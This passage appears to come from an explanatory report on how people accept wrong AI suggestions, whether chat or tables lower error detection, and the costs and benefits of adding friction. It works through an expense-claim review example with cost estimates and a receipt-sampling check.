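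The meal experiment complicates the argument because it involved no conversation. People chose from menus beside a list of AI suggestions with estimated figures, much as a workflow might present its results, and they still accepted the AI's wrong ingredient in nearly two-thirds of cases. The tasks and errors differed too much to compare this rate with the 79.8% from the puzzles, but the result shows that people readily accept wrong suggestions even without charm or fluent prose.

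The closest comparison is a study by Anderl and co-workers (2024). Yazan and colleagues report that readers in it found information more credible in a conversation than in static text, such as a Wikipedia article, and had more trouble detecting inaccuracies there. This supports part of the argument, but an encyclopedia article is also fluent prose, so the result is weak evidence about a table with 200 rows. Yazan and colleagues also describe a study by Kaiser and co-workers (2025) in which people using a chatbot visited fewer websites than people using a search engine but chose equally good options, so less checking doesn't always mean worse results.

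A table can also make results look certain. The word "pass" in 171 rows expresses no doubt, and the neat columns may suggest that the assistant read the receipts more precisely than it did. In a chat, the assistant might mention that it assumed all the amounts were in euros. The workflow's table has no place for that unless the designer provides one.

The experiment with planted mistakes in the expense verdicts could separate the effect of tone from the effect of prose if its written replies came in a warm and a plain version. If people missed more errors in the warm version than in the plain one, tone would be a cause. If they missed more in both versions than in the table, prose itself would be a cause, and asking the assistant to be less cheerful wouldn't fix that. Until somebody runs this experiment, the claim that chat lowers error detection is a plausible guess.

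### The price of friction

Friction is anything added to make an answer slower or harder to accept. Its most obvious drawback is the time it takes. A 30-second wait on each of the 200 claims would add 100 minutes, which costs €67 at €40 an hour. If the officer did other work while she waited, she wouldn't be thinking about the claim, which is the purpose of the delay.

The effect of annoyance is harder to estimate. The participants in the meal experiment spent about 15 minutes on it and couldn't turn the forcing designs off. An employee who faces the same delay every month may ask her colleague to remove it, or do the check in an ordinary chat instead. Approval requests seem to become less effective as users get used to them, and prompts to think could too. None of these studies followed people long enough to test this.

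Doubt about correct answers is the drawback designers are most likely to overlook, because each rejected answer looks like healthy scepticism. In Yazan's experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones and were slightly less accurate overall. Yu's older participants trusted the answers a little less when they saw the safety cues (5.20 out of 7, compared with 5.39), although the answers contained no errors.

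How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose the 30-second wait makes the officer more suspicious but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. She now queries 70% of the wrong verdicts instead of 60%, and 10% of the right ones instead of 5%. Each query takes two minutes.

| | 10 wrong verdicts | 2 wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors caught | 1 | 0.2 |
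| Extra false alarms | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Cost of waiting and extra queries | €81 | €80 |
| Cost per extra error caught | €81 | About €400 |

The better the assistant, the more right answers this kind of friction leads users to reject for each error they catch. The rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment avoided this trade-off, because people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

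The officer could save time by using the forcing function on only a sample of receipts. Before she sees any verdicts, the workflow could show her 20 random receipts and require her to enter each amount and currency. At 20 seconds each, this takes just under seven minutes. If the assistant misread the currency on 12 of the 200 receipts, the sample has about a 73% chance of including at least one of them. If it does, the workflow shows her that she entered francs and the assistant entered euros, which gives her a good reason to check every other Swiss receipt, including the one for claim 141.
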